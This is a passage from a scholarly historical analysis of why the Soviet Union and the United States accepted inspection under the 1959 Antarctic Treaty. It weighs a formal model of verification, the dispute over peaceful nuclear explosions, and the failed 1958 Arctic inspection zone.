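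In their model one state may arm and a rival tries to find out whether it is doing so. In each round the rival either offers to settle their disputes or acts against the first state, for example by attacking it or building up its own forces. The first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everybody learns of it. If the attempt fails, the rival detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the first state has admitted monitors. Monitoring can miss cheating but never produces a false positive. Admitting monitors may also improve the rival's prospects in a conflict.

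A deal deters secret arming if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,[W_n-V_p]-k$$

Here S is the two sides' combined surplus from the deal, W_n is what the first state could expect once it had armed, V_p is what it would get if the rival punished it, and δ is a discount on future gains. The left side is the reward the state would risk by cheating, multiplied by the chance of being caught. The right side is what it hopes to gain from arming, less the cost of trying. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. They also derive a maximum, the security requirement, above which the rival would do better to exploit what it had learned than to keep the deal. An agreement with inspectors is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

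It follows that a state can make an agreement without inspectors if its own intelligence already meets the minimum. It also follows that if inspection revealed nothing useful in a conflict, the two sides would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open itself up until detection was good enough. If exposure did little harm in Antarctica, that could therefore be enough by itself to explain Article VII, whatever the continent was worth.

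It also follows that refusing inspectors is poor evidence that a state intends to cheat. In the article's online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal the first state stays closed even though its rival already knows that it is arming. It does so only to protect its position in a conflict.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing the inspections that followed the 1991 Gulf War. Most of the obstruction took place at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the facilities of the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The same office had the job of hiding the weapons programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. In the 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspection because foreigners would see how low its stocks of war material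 had fallen. In the same period the great powers did limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count from outside the shipyards.

These cases show that exposure can block a deal. They show less clearly what happens when exposure does almost no harm, because Coe and Vaynman study military rivalries in which it usually did serious harm. Their main example of a milder trade-off is the INF Treaty of 1987, for which negotiators redesigned the inspections to protect secrets. Antarctica is a useful case because little redesign was necessary. The Soviet government understood the general danger. According to Coe and Vaynman, it noted in a 1959 disarmament proposal at the United Nations that inspections would reveal information harmful to security.

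### The condition with invented numbers

A simpler version of the condition keeps the two costs apart. Let b be what a state gains if its rival gives up the forbidden activity, and r its own cost of restraint. Let m be a level of monitoring, d(m) the chance that it exposes a violation, and e(m) the cost of exposure that comes with it. A deal exists only if there is some m for which, on each side,

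$$d(m) \ge \frac{r}{b} \quad\text{and}\quad e(m) < b-r$$

The first part requires monitoring good enough to detect cheating. A cheat saves r but loses b if the other side finds out and stops complying, so cheating brings no expected gain when d(m) times b is at least r. The second part requires the burden of inspection on each side to be less than the deal is otherwise worth to it. Coe and Vaynman derive their upper limit differently, from the inspecting state's temptation to use what it has learned, but in both versions too much exposure makes the deal unworkable.

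Suppose, for illustration, that the two superpowers are in the same position, and that b is 10 and r is 2 in Antarctica, while b is 50 and r is 30 for a ban on underground nuclear tests. Monitoring in Antarctica then needs at least a 0.2 chance of exposing a violation and must cost less than 8. Monitoring the test ban needs at least a 0.6 chance and must cost less than 20. The table gives invented values for three levels of monitoring.

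| Level of monitoring | Antarctica: chance of exposing a violation | Antarctica: cost of exposure | Test ban: chance of exposing a violation | Test ban: cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A few visits a year | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Free access at any time | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 40 |

In Antarctica, either a few inspection visits a year or free access would be enough. Neither would work for a ban on all nuclear tests, because a few visits would detect too little and free access would impose twice the burden the agreement could bear. If the ban covered only atmospheric tests, and instruments abroad had a 0.9 chance of detecting one, the two sides could do without inspectors, as they did in 1963.

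I chose these numbers to fit the history, so the fit proves nothing.

Swapping some of them between the two cases is more informative. If Antarctica has the test ban's stakes, with b at 50 and r at 30, but keeps its own exposure costs, a few visits no longer detect enough. Free access still does, at a cost of 1, so the deal survives. If Antarctica instead keeps its own small stakes but its stations are as sensitive as Soviet territory, a few visits cost 12 and free access costs 40. Watching from outside detects too little and any visit costs more than the deal is worth, so the deal fails even though very little is at stake. In this example, the low cost of exposure makes free access bearable, and the low cost of restraint only reduces how much inspection the parties need.

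The example also shows why Daniels and Filippov could drop the limit on observers so easily in April 1959, since a limit would have saved each side only half a point.

The simple version leaves out bargaining over other matters. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the rival can make up for what a state loses by restraining itself with concessions elsewhere, so both sides can always gain from a deal. In the simple version, a deal also fails if r is greater than b, which would describe a government that prefers an arms race to a ban. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats whether adversaries are willing to strike a deal at all as a question that comes before verification. That seems right for the nuclear test talks, where officials on both sides wanted to keep testing.

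### What Antarctica was worth to the two governments

The American delegation had instructions not to sign the treaty without an effective right of inspection, so Washington thought that somebody might one day want to break it. If nothing had been at stake, r would have been zero and nobody would have needed inspectors. The question is how strong Washington thought that temptation would be.

American officials thought very little was at stake in Antarctica in the near future. In June 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that he saw no need for the government to spend more on Antarctic science than it wanted to, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). Eisenhower thought the country would probably need no permanent stations there after the International Geophysical Year. Charles Wilson, the defence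 secretary, complained about the expense. The council agreed to consider replacing stations with occasional expeditions, which suggests that it did not think its rival could use Antarctica against the United States.

In an estimate of February 1958, the CIA and the service intelligence branches reached a similar view of Soviet aims. They judged that the Soviet programme was larger than economic, political or direct military needs required. They thought a major reason for it was to collect scientific data, some of it with practical uses, since Antarctic weather might affect forecasts for Soviet farming and for the shipping route along the Arctic coast. They considered missile tests, bases for submarines or aircraft, and a military communications network possible but unlikely. They added that the area might become useful for tracking satellites. When India first proposed a ban in 1956, nobody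 had set off a nuclear weapon in Antarctica or planned to, according to *Cold Calculations*.

Prestige and territory did matter, however. The same analysts believed that Moscow would insist on a position in Antarctica at least equal to any other country's. At the January 1958 meeting on Antarctica, according to the State Department, Admiral Burke complained that the Navy was spending a great deal at McMurdo Bay, in the sector that New Zealand claims, and might be "building a house on someone else's lot". He suggested that Australia, New Zealand and the United States might jointly assert sovereignty over the areas they claimed. Two weeks later General Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the Chiefs opposed internationalization and that the United States should be ready to assert claims.

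In March 1958 Burke gave the National Security Council the Chiefs' reasons for keeping the Soviet Union out. They argued that the United States had had unhappy experiences negotiating with the Russians, and that other countries with interests in Antarctica might not share American views. They also argued that the Soviet Union could use the proposal as propaganda and might suggest applying the same scheme to other parts of the world. Burke added that the Soviet claim was very weak, since the explorer Bellingshausen had sailed round the continent in 1819–20 without landing. Eisenhower said that Burke had not addressed Dulles's point about a Soviet base.

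Hardly any of this concerns what a country would lose by accepting limits or by opening its activities to inspection. The Chiefs wanted American claims and no Soviet voice in running the continent, and Article IV of the treaty later met part of that concern. Burke worried about the precedent for other parts of the world. Moscow had more reason than Washington to share that worry, because Western governments could have cited Antarctica when they asked for inspection inside Russia. American officials seem to have made little use of the argument, but Soviet leaders could not have known that when they agreed to inspection. Their agreement is therefore a little harder to explain by indifference than it looks.

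Dulles made the best case that the stakes might be high. He said everyone agreed that nobody was likely to use Antarctica for military purposes soon, but that people had not thought much of Alaska either when the United States bought it. A state's cost of restraint includes the chance that the military use it gives up will become valuable later. In the invented example, a cost of 2 could stand for a one-in-twenty chance of a future use worth 40. If the chance were one in five, the cost would rise to 8. Monitoring would then need a 0.8 chance of exposing a violation and would have to cost less than 2. Free access still meets both conditions, but a few visits a year no longer do. Dulles's worry about the next twenty or twenty-five years is therefore a reason to want more inspection, and it does not make inspection unacceptable as long as the cost of being inspected stays low.

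Others were more alarmed than Dulles. The CIA's November 1958 draft, written while diplomats were already discussing a treaty, describes a Soviet plan to expand to eight or nine stations. One would be less than 1,500 miles from South America, near the approaches to Drake Passage, the sea route between the two continents. The draft reports that the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had told an American that his country was considering launching satellites from Antarctica. It finds no technical advantage in such launches, but says that the implied ability to launch military missiles from Antarctica would have a profound effect on the countries of the southern hemisphere. It even raises the possibility that Soviet whaling ships could carry missiles. The paper is a third draft that argues for a larger American programme, so its drafters had a reason to make the threat look big, and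 it carries less weight than the February estimate, on which the intelligence agencies had agreed. Still, it shows that some officials thought Antarctica mattered.

### What there was to see

The evidence that exposure carried little risk is better, though imperfect. In the records of the three meetings of early 1958, nobody objects that Soviet observers might learn American secrets in Antarctica. Eisenhower seems to have worried about the work inspection would involve and Quarles about the expense, while Daniels saw the chance to watch the Soviets as a reason for a regime. These men were discussing a joint administration, and the draft article on observers came months later, so their silence is weaker evidence than it would have been in 1959. But the Chiefs were looking for objections and would probably have raised this one if they had believed it.

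The Soviets did have something to protect. The November draft criticizes them for refusing to share some results of their Antarctic work, mainly hydrographic charts, depth soundings, radar photographs, large-scale maps and gravity measurements. It treats the imbalance as something that could have military consequences in the long run. Gravity data, for instance, helped to fix positions on the globe accurately enough for guided missiles. But observers have no right to copy records, so most of this material stayed out of their reach, and the qualified duty to exchange scientific results left room to hold some of it back. The parties could thus let observers walk through every station and still protect the information they most wanted to keep. A government could also keep secret equipment away from observers by leaving it at home, which it cannot do with a missile plant.

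The military stakes in Antarctica were low in 1959, and officials at the time saw them as low, at least for the next few years. But they were unsure about the longer term, and they cared about prestige and territory throughout. *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014), a study of the Eisenhower administration's meetings, suggests that the apparent lack of urgency may have encouraged officials to speak frankly and the government to release the key documents later. If so, this debate is unusually well documented partly because it mattered less than others.

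All of this comes from American records, and nobody in Washington knew what the Soviet leaders thought the continent was worth. The CIA expected Moscow to decide on wider grounds, including its posture in other negotiations with the West, and suggested that it might soften its position to avoid appearing unreasonable. The CIA made this forecast more than a year before Menshikov told Daniels that he foresaw no major difficulties over observers. If the forecast was right, the Soviet Union gained more from the treaty than the absence of American bases. The analysts also thought that Moscow might join even without a veto if the regime did not control Soviet operations. Observers under Article VII can inspect and report, but they cannot stop operations.

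## The view that a ban on weapons not yet deployed is easy to inspect

Observers found little to see in Antarctica partly because the treaty came early. In 1959 no government kept weapons on the continent, so nobody had to dismantle anything, and no armed service or industry lost a programme. The treaty also banned all weapons instead of allowing a certain number, so any weapon inspectors found would be a violation, and they did not need to count or measure. These two facts suggest another explanation of Article VII.

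### Nothing to destroy and nothing to count

The INF Treaty of 1987, by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, shows how much work the Antarctic parties avoided. By the American count, the Soviet Union had 670 such missiles with 1,550 warheads and the United States had 348 with one warhead each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact Would Create Most Intrusive Scheme Ever to Monitor Compliance*. Each government had to tell the other how many missiles it had, where they were and which plants and storage sites served them. The United States wanted to visit every site to check these lists, while the Soviet Union wanted to limit the visits. According to the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, inspectors could then count the missiles, watch their destruction, confirm that none remained and return to the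 old sites at short notice. No party had deployed weapons in Antarctica, so observers there had no stockpile to verify or destruction to watch.

The same negotiations support the argument about complete bans. Under an earlier plan, each side would have kept 100 warheads and sent inspectors to the other's missile plants to track weapons from the factory to their bases. When the two governments moved towards a worldwide ban, American officials said these inspections would no longer be necessary because the factory would have to be eliminated too. *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes one of them as saying, "It is easier to detect cheating if there are no missiles around, obviously." The officials had a reason to stress how much simpler a ban would be, since they were also denying that Washington had softened its demands, but their reasoning still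 holds.

Suppose a government keeps three missiles at each of 50 bases. If a treaty bans the missile, inspectors can prove a violation by visiting any one of the bases. If the treaty allows 100, they have to count the missiles at 34 bases to prove one, and the government must not move any in the meantime. The parties can make this easier by declaring and labelling every permitted missile, so that any unlabelled missile is a violation. But then each side tells its rival where its permitted missiles are, which a ban would not require.

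Some limits also require measurement. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s compliance became a major question between them, according to Brookings' *Russia denies it violates the INF Treaty*. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concludes in an assessment of verification that inspection deters secret violations large enough to matter militarily, but does little to stop a state from slightly exceeding a limit or reading an ambiguous clause in its own favour. A complete ban has no limit to exceed, though it can still have ambiguous clauses.

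The Geneva talks show that a complete ban can still be hard to inspect. The Western governments first sought a total test ban, so inspectors would not have had to count or measure anything, but they would still have had to tell explosions from earthquakes. Under a complete ban, any banned item or activity that inspectors find is proof of a violation, but the ban does not make it easier to find. The Antarctic rule was simple to inspect because of the kind of thing it banned, since an observer can recognise a missile base or a fortification on sight. Governments also did not always think that a broader ban was easier to enforce. *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019) reports that American officials successfully argued that a broader ban on the seabed would be harder to enforce.

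### Armed forces without weapons

Antarctica had no deployed weapons before the treaty, but armed forces were already operating there. In 1946–47 the United States Navy sent about 4,700 men and 13 ships on Operation Highjump, which trained crews and tested equipment in polar conditions. In February 1952, during the dispute over territorial claims, an Argentine naval party at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula, fired over the heads of a British team that had come to rebuild a base. From 1949 Argentina, Britain and Chile declared each year that they saw no need to send warships south of 60°S beyond customary movements, but they had no inspectors to check this.

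American officials had not given up on claiming territory either. A policy paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* described the immediate question as "not whether to assert a claim but when". Because an early claim might spoil scientific cooperation, the paper recommended waiting until the International Geophysical Year ended, unless the Soviet Union claimed territory first.

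Armed forces also ran much of the Antarctic supply work, and their governments wanted this to continue. The State Department index to the period lists ten pages on the peaceful use of military personnel, nearly as many as on inspection. Article I allows military personnel and equipment to be used for peaceful purposes, so observers must judge what a naval unit is there to do. That exception does not extend to weapons, so the claim that complete bans are simple to check is sound for them. The claim is weaker for "measures of a military nature" in general, where inspectors face the kind of ambiguity that SIPRI considered hard to police.

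People had also thought of using Antarctica for nuclear tests. In 1954 Walter Sullivan, the science editor of the *New York Times*, wrote that the continent had no native population and that its smooth snow would preserve the effects of a weapon for later study. It was also so remote that the Soviet Union might be unable to detect American tests there by sampling the air. The next year a Soviet newspaper suggested that the United States intended to test there. The rumour spread through Chile, where a retired colonel predicted hurricanes and tidal waves.

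India proposed a ban in 1956, partly because it feared that explosions might stop the monsoon. American officials privately assured India that they had no plans for tests "at present" and underlined the word "present" (Musto, *Cold Calculations*).

### The quarrel over peaceful nuclear explosions

All twelve delegations at the Washington conference agreed that Article I would forbid weapons tests, and none defended them. They argued over peaceful nuclear explosions. The subject had received little attention in the preparatory meetings, partly because some representatives feared that raising it would cause a deadlock. American instructions also advised against naming nuclear weapons in the treaty. The State Department thought the general ban on non-peaceful activity covered them and feared that a list of peaceful uses would restrict what the Defense Department could do in Antarctica.

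The United States had a programme that might one day have used such explosions. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research and weapons production, set up Project Plowshare to study the use of nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbours, reaching minerals and creating water supplies. Its scientists hoped to develop "clean" devices that released no dangerous radioactivity. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, also expected the project to make world opinion friendlier to weapons tests. But according to *Cold Calculations*, Plowshare never drew up plans for Antarctica.

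On 19 October 1959, four days into the conference, the Argentine delegate Adolfo Scilingo surprised the others by proposing a ban on all nuclear explosions, because of the danger of fallout in the Southern Hemisphere. Herman Phleger, the head of the American delegation, replied that this was a worldwide problem for the Geneva talks and that the conference should not put arbitrary restrictions on science. The Soviet Union, Britain and France agreed that the question was outside the conference's scope. Argentina withdrew the proposal the next day, but its neighbours kept raising the subject. Australia's delegates pointed out that winds from Antarctica would carry fallout over the millions of people in the south of their country. The United States then suggested referring the question to the Geneva talks and the IAEA through the United Nations. Richard Casey, the head of the Australian delegation,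 objected that the conference would be handing "a matter of vital concern" to others without discussing it.

Argentina and Australia offered a compromise on 28 October. Their joint article would have forbidden all non-military nuclear detonations and all disposal of fissionable waste in Antarctica "except after prior notice to and consultation among the High Contracting Parties". A government planning an explosion would have had to announce it and listen to objections, but could still have gone ahead. Phleger accepted the article on that understanding. He wanted to keep the option of using nuclear devices in seismology and in exploring the earth's crust, and he also spoke of a nuclear power station at the South Pole.

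The Soviet delegation alone opposed the compromise. On 3 November, according to Phleger's delegation, it proposed ending the sentence at "Antarctica", which would have made the ban complete. It argued that the exception would undermine Article I and complicate inspection, but said it could accept a treaty with no article on the subject. Grigory Tunkin, one of the leading Soviet delegates, said he could not understand why countries that feared explosions were proposing to authorise them. Argentina and Chile also preferred prohibition but were ready to accept less. New Zealand ranked a complete ban first, explosions with unanimous consent second, and the joint proposal third.

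Opinion in Argentina then changed the negotiations. President Arturo Frondizi had told an American diplomat on 5 November that the joint proposal was "perfectly satisfactory". Officials in his foreign ministry disagreed, saying the public was still alarmed by the ARGUS tests, in which the United States had exploded nuclear weapons high above the South Atlantic in 1958. Local elections were due in March, and deputies from Frondizi's own party had questioned ministry officials about the treaty. On 10 November the Argentine Congress resolved that no nuclear explosions should take place in Antarctica, and the next day the delegation in Washington asked for a permanent ban.

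The table follows the three governments through the conference, mainly as Musto describes them.

| 1959 | Argentina | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 October | Proposed a complete ban, then withdrew it | Thought the question beyond the conference | Opposed any restriction on peaceful explosions |
| 28 October–3 November | Proposed notice and consultation, with Australia | Wanted a complete ban or no article | Accepted notice and consultation |
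| 11–12 November | Returned to a complete ban | Offered exceptions if every Consultative Party consented | Objected to the veto, then decided it could accept |
| 17 November | Still wanted a ban | Proposed a ban subject to later general agreements | Phleger concluded that the treaty must do without explosions |
| 24–28 November | Accepted Article V | Went back on the clause about general agreements, then accepted it | Accepted a complete ban, subject to such agreements |

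The Soviet offer of 11 November angered Phleger because it gave Moscow a veto over American explosions, and since 1946 Washington had refused disarmament agreements that contained a Soviet veto. The State Department nevertheless let him accept it, and newspapers then reported that the matter was settled. According to the Press' *Ban On Antarctic Military A-Tests* (1959), the delegates had reportedly agreed on 19 November to allow scientific explosions in strictly limited cases, with unanimous consent each time. But two days earlier the Soviet delegation had changed its position again. It proposed a ban that any later general agreement on nuclear energy would supersede, an idea it had dismissed when Australia suggested it. The other delegates responded with what a British report called "a stunned silence".

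Phleger accepted a ban on those terms on 24 November, saying that the Soviet arguments had not convinced him and that he was agreeing only to obtain a treaty. The Soviet delegates then resisted the clause on general agreements, which they themselves had proposed. According to the Australian delegation, Tunkin accepted it after an 11 to 1 vote and some strong talking among the heads of delegation. All twelve countries agreed on Article V on 28 November. It satisfied Argentina by banning all nuclear explosions, but the clause on general agreements left open the possibility of peaceful ones, which Washington had defended, if the Geneva talks ever produced rules for them.

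### Why an exception would have complicated inspection

The Soviet point about inspection was a good one, whatever the motive for it. Under a complete ban, any nuclear device an observer found in Antarctica would have been a violation. Under the joint proposal, he would have had to establish that it was the device its owners had announced and that they were not using it to develop a weapon. *Cold Calculations* reports that nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test by technical means, then or later. The observer would have needed to know how the device worked, which was what its owners most wanted to keep from him. Since Article VII makes no exception for secret equipment, the joint proposal would have forced the United States either to show Soviet observers a nuclear device or to restrict their access.

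American officials faced the same difficulty in the test ban talks. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that in June 1960 Christian Herter, Dulles's successor as secretary of state, asked colleagues to consider how to ensure that nobody used the research programme's explosions to develop weapons.

It is less clear that concern about inspection determined Soviet behaviour. A delegation that mainly wanted simple inspection would hardly have offered to leave explosions out of the treaty, unless it thought Article I already forbade any that could pass for a weapons test. Some British officials thought Moscow feared an American weapons test disguised as a peaceful one. Phleger suspected that the Soviets either wanted no prohibition or were trying to improve their position in Geneva. There they wanted to ban explosions first and discuss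 exceptions afterwards, while the Western governments wanted the opposite order. The repeated changes of position fit Phleger's suspicion better than they fit a steady concern about inspection. American officials also thought the Argentine proposal had caught the Soviet delegation unprepared.

Article V allows nuclear reactors, although Scilingo said that Tunkin had privately sought Argentine support for a ban that would have covered them. From 1962 to 1972 the United States ran one at McMurdo Station, its main base. The reactor had 438 recorded malfunctions and slightly contaminated nearly 12,400 tons of soil. An observer who found radioactivity there could not have taken it as proof of a violation, though a nuclear explosion would still have been proof.

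### Bans on what nobody yet wants

The dispute over peaceful nuclear explosions counts against the idea that early bans are easy to agree on. Nobody had set off a nuclear device in Antarctica, yet the American delegation spent most of a six-week conference trying to keep the option, and the question was the last one settled. The delegation was not resisting inspection, and American officials later used inspection to defend the ban. In June 1960 Senator Clair Engle of California opposed Article V because the United States might want Antarctica for weapons tests, blasting harbours, melting ice or storing radioactive waste. An unsigned paper among Phleger's documents, apparently a reply to Engle, argues that the United States had always offered to ban explosions under adequate inspection, and that the Soviets could question its good faith if it rejected a treaty with "foolproof" controls.

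But American resistance ended quickly once officials asked who wanted these explosions. On 11 November Larkin Farinholt, the State Department's deputy science adviser, warned Phleger that the United States might appear to be "fighting to have nuclear explosions in the Antarctic". Officials realised around then that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown any special interest in setting them off there, and that the treaty would bar the Defense Department from doing so anyway. No agency had asked the diplomats to protect this option. This supports the reply that early bans succeed because they forbid what nobody yet wants. If so, the Antarctic ban shows little about whether governments would accept bans on, or inspection of, an activity to which an agency has already committed staff and money.

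The Soviet record also supports the reply. Moscow had no programme of peaceful nuclear explosions until the mid-1960s, so in 1959 it was demanding that others give up something it was not doing. If the conference had met in 1966, both superpowers might have had programmes to defend. Peaceful explosions still had supporters outside Antarctica. In February 1969 the State Department announced that Washington would join a study of using nuclear explosions to make a harbour in Australia, and the Soviet ambassador raised the matter on instructions from his government, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Nobody developed clean devices, and the method did not prove economical.

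Even if this reply is right, early bans are still useful because they can prevent governments from acquiring an interest in the activity. Phleger recalled that the thought of missile bases in Antarctica, within range of southern Africa, South America, Australia and New Zealand, had given the negotiations great urgency. Even so, the Defense Department attached conditions to its consent. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's former national security adviser, said the department had agreed only because it expected a great propaganda gain. The department was giving up little in Antarctica but expected to want more freedom in outer space, so it told the State Department that the treaty must not become a precedent there.

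The nuclear ban also needed people determined to get it. Moore (2008), in *Particular generalisation*, emphasises the influence of the anti-nuclear movement on the treaty and argues that American policy in Antarctica was more strategic and less enlightened than its reputation suggests. Musto faults Moore for passing over the dispute about peaceful explosions, but his own account supports a similar conclusion, since the United States gave way under pressure from governments whose voters feared fallout. Without that pressure, the treaty would probably have contained an exception for notified explosions, and inspectors would have had the harder task that the Soviet delegates described.

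The Arctic offers a rough comparison, because it was just as cold and remote but military aircraft already flew over it. In 1957 the Soviet Union proposed banning training flights with nuclear weapons there, and the United States answered with a proposal for an inspection zone. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that photographs would show only "pictures of ice, snow and polar bears". The inspection proposal had failed by the time of the Washington conference, where inspection of Antarctica was agreed. This contrast fits the view that inspection is easier to accept before deployment. But the Arctic also includes Soviet and American territory, so the comparison cannot show whether deployment or territory made the difference.

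## The view that inspection was accepted because it took place outside national territory

The American offer to inspect the Arctic, which Gromyko had mocked in 1957, came before the United Nations Security Council in the spring of 1958. The Soviet Union vetoed it on 2 May, the same date as the American invitation to the Antarctic conference. Nineteen months later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that let American observers go anywhere in Antarctica. Both regions were cold, remote and thinly peopled, but part of the Arctic was Soviet territory.

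This view rests on the premise that Soviet secrecy protected the country itself. An American could inspect Mirny, the main Soviet base on the Antarctic coast, without crossing the Soviet border, and would see only what the expedition had brought with it.

So far, this view repeats the argument about low exposure and adds a reason why exposure was low. It goes further if national territory matters in itself. A government that objects to foreign officials on its soil should refuse inspectors even in districts that hold no secrets, whereas a government that cares only about its secrets should admit them there.

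### Observers on disputed ground

Governments ordinarily expect foreign officials to investigate on their territory only with their consent, and a state that lets others come and go freely may seem to concede that it is not fully in charge. Article IV removed this worry in Antarctica by freezing all territorial claims.

Governments had already tried a similar formula on a small scale. In May 1958 the United States and Australia arranged to jointly run Wilkes Station, in the sector Australia claims (Hayton 1958, *Polar Problems and International Law*). The Americans left their buildings and supplies, Australia was to take over the administration, and both governments declared that this would not affect either country's claims. The arrangement shows that a claimant could let foreigners work on land it considered its own if everyone agreed beforehand that their presence had no bearing on sovereignty.

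The Soviet Union had less to worry about than Australia did, because it had made no claim and did not regard any part of Antarctica as Soviet land. It also did not keep to one sector. In August 1958 it announced plans for a station in Queen Maud Land, which Norway claims, and another on the coast of the Bellingshausen Sea. It was already building stations without asking claimants, so a rule that let observers go everywhere without asking them suited it. By accepting Article VII, the Soviet Union gave up no territorial position and gained a right of entry to every sector that others claimed.

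The treaty dealt with the observers' own legal position but did not say that a claimant must stay out of disputes between other countries' personnel in the sector it claimed. Hayton pointed out in 1960 that a dispute could arise between the scientists or observers of two countries inside a sector claimed by a third, and that it was unclear what part, if any, the claimant would have in it. A claimant that wanted to assert itself could have used such an incident to do so.

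### Open skies

The best evidence that the Soviet government was especially protective of its own territory is its response to "open skies". At the Geneva summit of July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The proposal would have covered both homelands and banned no weapons. It was meant to warn each side of a surprise attack.

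Moscow did not agree. Marshal Bulganin, the Soviet premier, instead proposed fixed control posts of the kind Khrushchev was still offering Harriman in 1963. Moscow would know in advance where those posts were, whereas aerial photography could record anything beneath the aircraft.

The United States also had less to lose from aerial photographs than the Soviet Union, because foreign governments could already learn a great deal about American forces from newspapers. When the Soviet Union complained in 1958 about the flights of American nuclear bombers, it cited United Press dispatches, one of which, by the agency's president, described the bombers' readiness and procedures in some detail. Washington would have learned much more from an exchange of photographs than Moscow would have. In Antarctica the two sides were closer to equal, because neither had much there that the other did not already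 know about.

In the autumn of 1956 the United States made a far more modest proposal for reciprocal flights to observe Arctic ice for the International Geophysical Year. The Soviet Union did not take up the offer. The ice itself probably held no military secrets, but the flights would also have brought aircraft near the Soviet northern coast.

The Soviet position hardened further after the U-2 was shot down. In the Security Council debate, the United States argued that sending one unarmed, single-engined aircraft with one man aboard was no act of aggression. According to the United Nations record, the Soviet delegate found this argument "peculiar and absurd". Six months earlier his government had signed the Antarctic Treaty, and it ratified the treaty in November 1960. The fourth paragraph of the treaty's inspection article allows American aircraft to fly over any Soviet station in Antarctica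 at any time. The U-2 had flown without permission, which accounts for some of the anger, but Moscow had also refused permission whenever Washington asked for it. In effect the Soviet Union accepted open skies over Antarctica, where it owned no land.

### How far the Arctic zone reached

After open skies failed, Dulles told reporters in May 1957 that the United States would be willing to start inspection in a limited area such as the Arctic, to keep the whole process from getting bogged down. Under the *Department of State Position Paper* of June 1957, American negotiators would first propose a zone covering the continental United States, Alaska, Canada if it consented, and all Soviet territory. If Moscow refused, they would accept a limited zone "in order to start an inspection technique".

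The limited zone covered everything north of the Arctic Circle except Swedish and Finnish land, along with all of Alaska and the Aleutian Islands. On the Soviet side it also included all territory east of 160° East, the Kamchatka Peninsula and the Kurile Islands. Canada, Denmark and Norway would have had to agree, since parts of northern Canada, Greenland and northern Norway lay inside it. Ground and air teams would inspect the zone using radar and communications equipment.

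This thinly populated area included Murmansk, home to much of the Soviet northern fleet; the nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya; and the Pacific submarine base at Petropavlovsk. The position paper also called for the parties to exchange, within three months, inventories of their fixed military installations in the zone and the numbers and locations of forces there. An attacker could have used such an inventory as a list of targets.

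American officials were cautious about their own territory too. The paper forbids negotiators to offer more American land in exchange for more Soviet land without a further decision by the government. It also provides for an inspection board that could make no significant decision without the American vote. The United States was asking for a veto over inspectors in its own country a year before it began resisting the Soviet demand for one in Geneva. Its instructions for Antarctica contained no comparable safeguard, and it agreed to drop even a limit on the number of observers. This is good evidence for the view that place matters, because the more open of the two governments behaved differently when the inspectors would be on its own territory.

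### The veto of 2 May 1958

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the Security Council that American aircraft armed with nuclear bombs were flying towards Soviet frontiers. It proposed a resolution on 21 April and withdrew it the same day. To prepare for the debate, the American official Walmsley had drafted resolutions for the Council in *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter*, including one meant to counter a possible Soviet call for a summit conference. The State Department list of papers includes a telephone call soon afterwards in which Dulles and Quarles discussed a proposal to declare the Arctic an inspection zone.

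The American draft resolution reached the Council on 28 April. That day Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, argued that both countries' growing ability to launch a massive surprise attack made it necessary to allay fears. Sweden then proposed an amendment describing talks on the zone as useful preparation for discussing disarmament at a summit, and the United States accepted the amendment.

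The UN Security Council voted on the resolution on the afternoon of 2 May, at its second meeting that day. *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) records ten votes in favour, from Canada, China, Colombia, France, Iraq, Japan, Panama, Sweden, Britain and the United States. The Soviet Union cast the only vote against, which defeated the resolution. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1958* confirms the date and the count. The Council then rejected a Soviet draft by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining. The draft called on the United States to stop sending armed bombers towards other countries' frontiers and recommended a summit that would consider, among other things, how to prevent surprise attack.

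Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative, said it was the eighty-third Soviet veto. He argued that Moscow could not believe its own complaint, since it had turned down inspectors who would have addressed the danger it described. He suspected the complaint was an attempt to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks". Guillaume Georges-Picot of France asked why a government that called the danger urgent wanted to leave it to a conference with no set date.

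Arkady Sobolev, for the Soviet Union, replied that the American proposal would put inspectors in the Arctic but do nothing to stop the bomber flights. He added that Washington had insisted on a vote whose result everyone knew in order to collect another Soviet veto. He was probably partly right, because a government that expects to negotiate does not usually press for a vote it is bound to lose. But the United States continued to pursue the subject after the veto. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, his answer to Khrushchev's letter of 9 May, Eisenhower promised to write again about surprise attack and the Arctic zone. On 31 July the American ambassador in Moscow asked for talks on methods of inspection to guard against such an attack.

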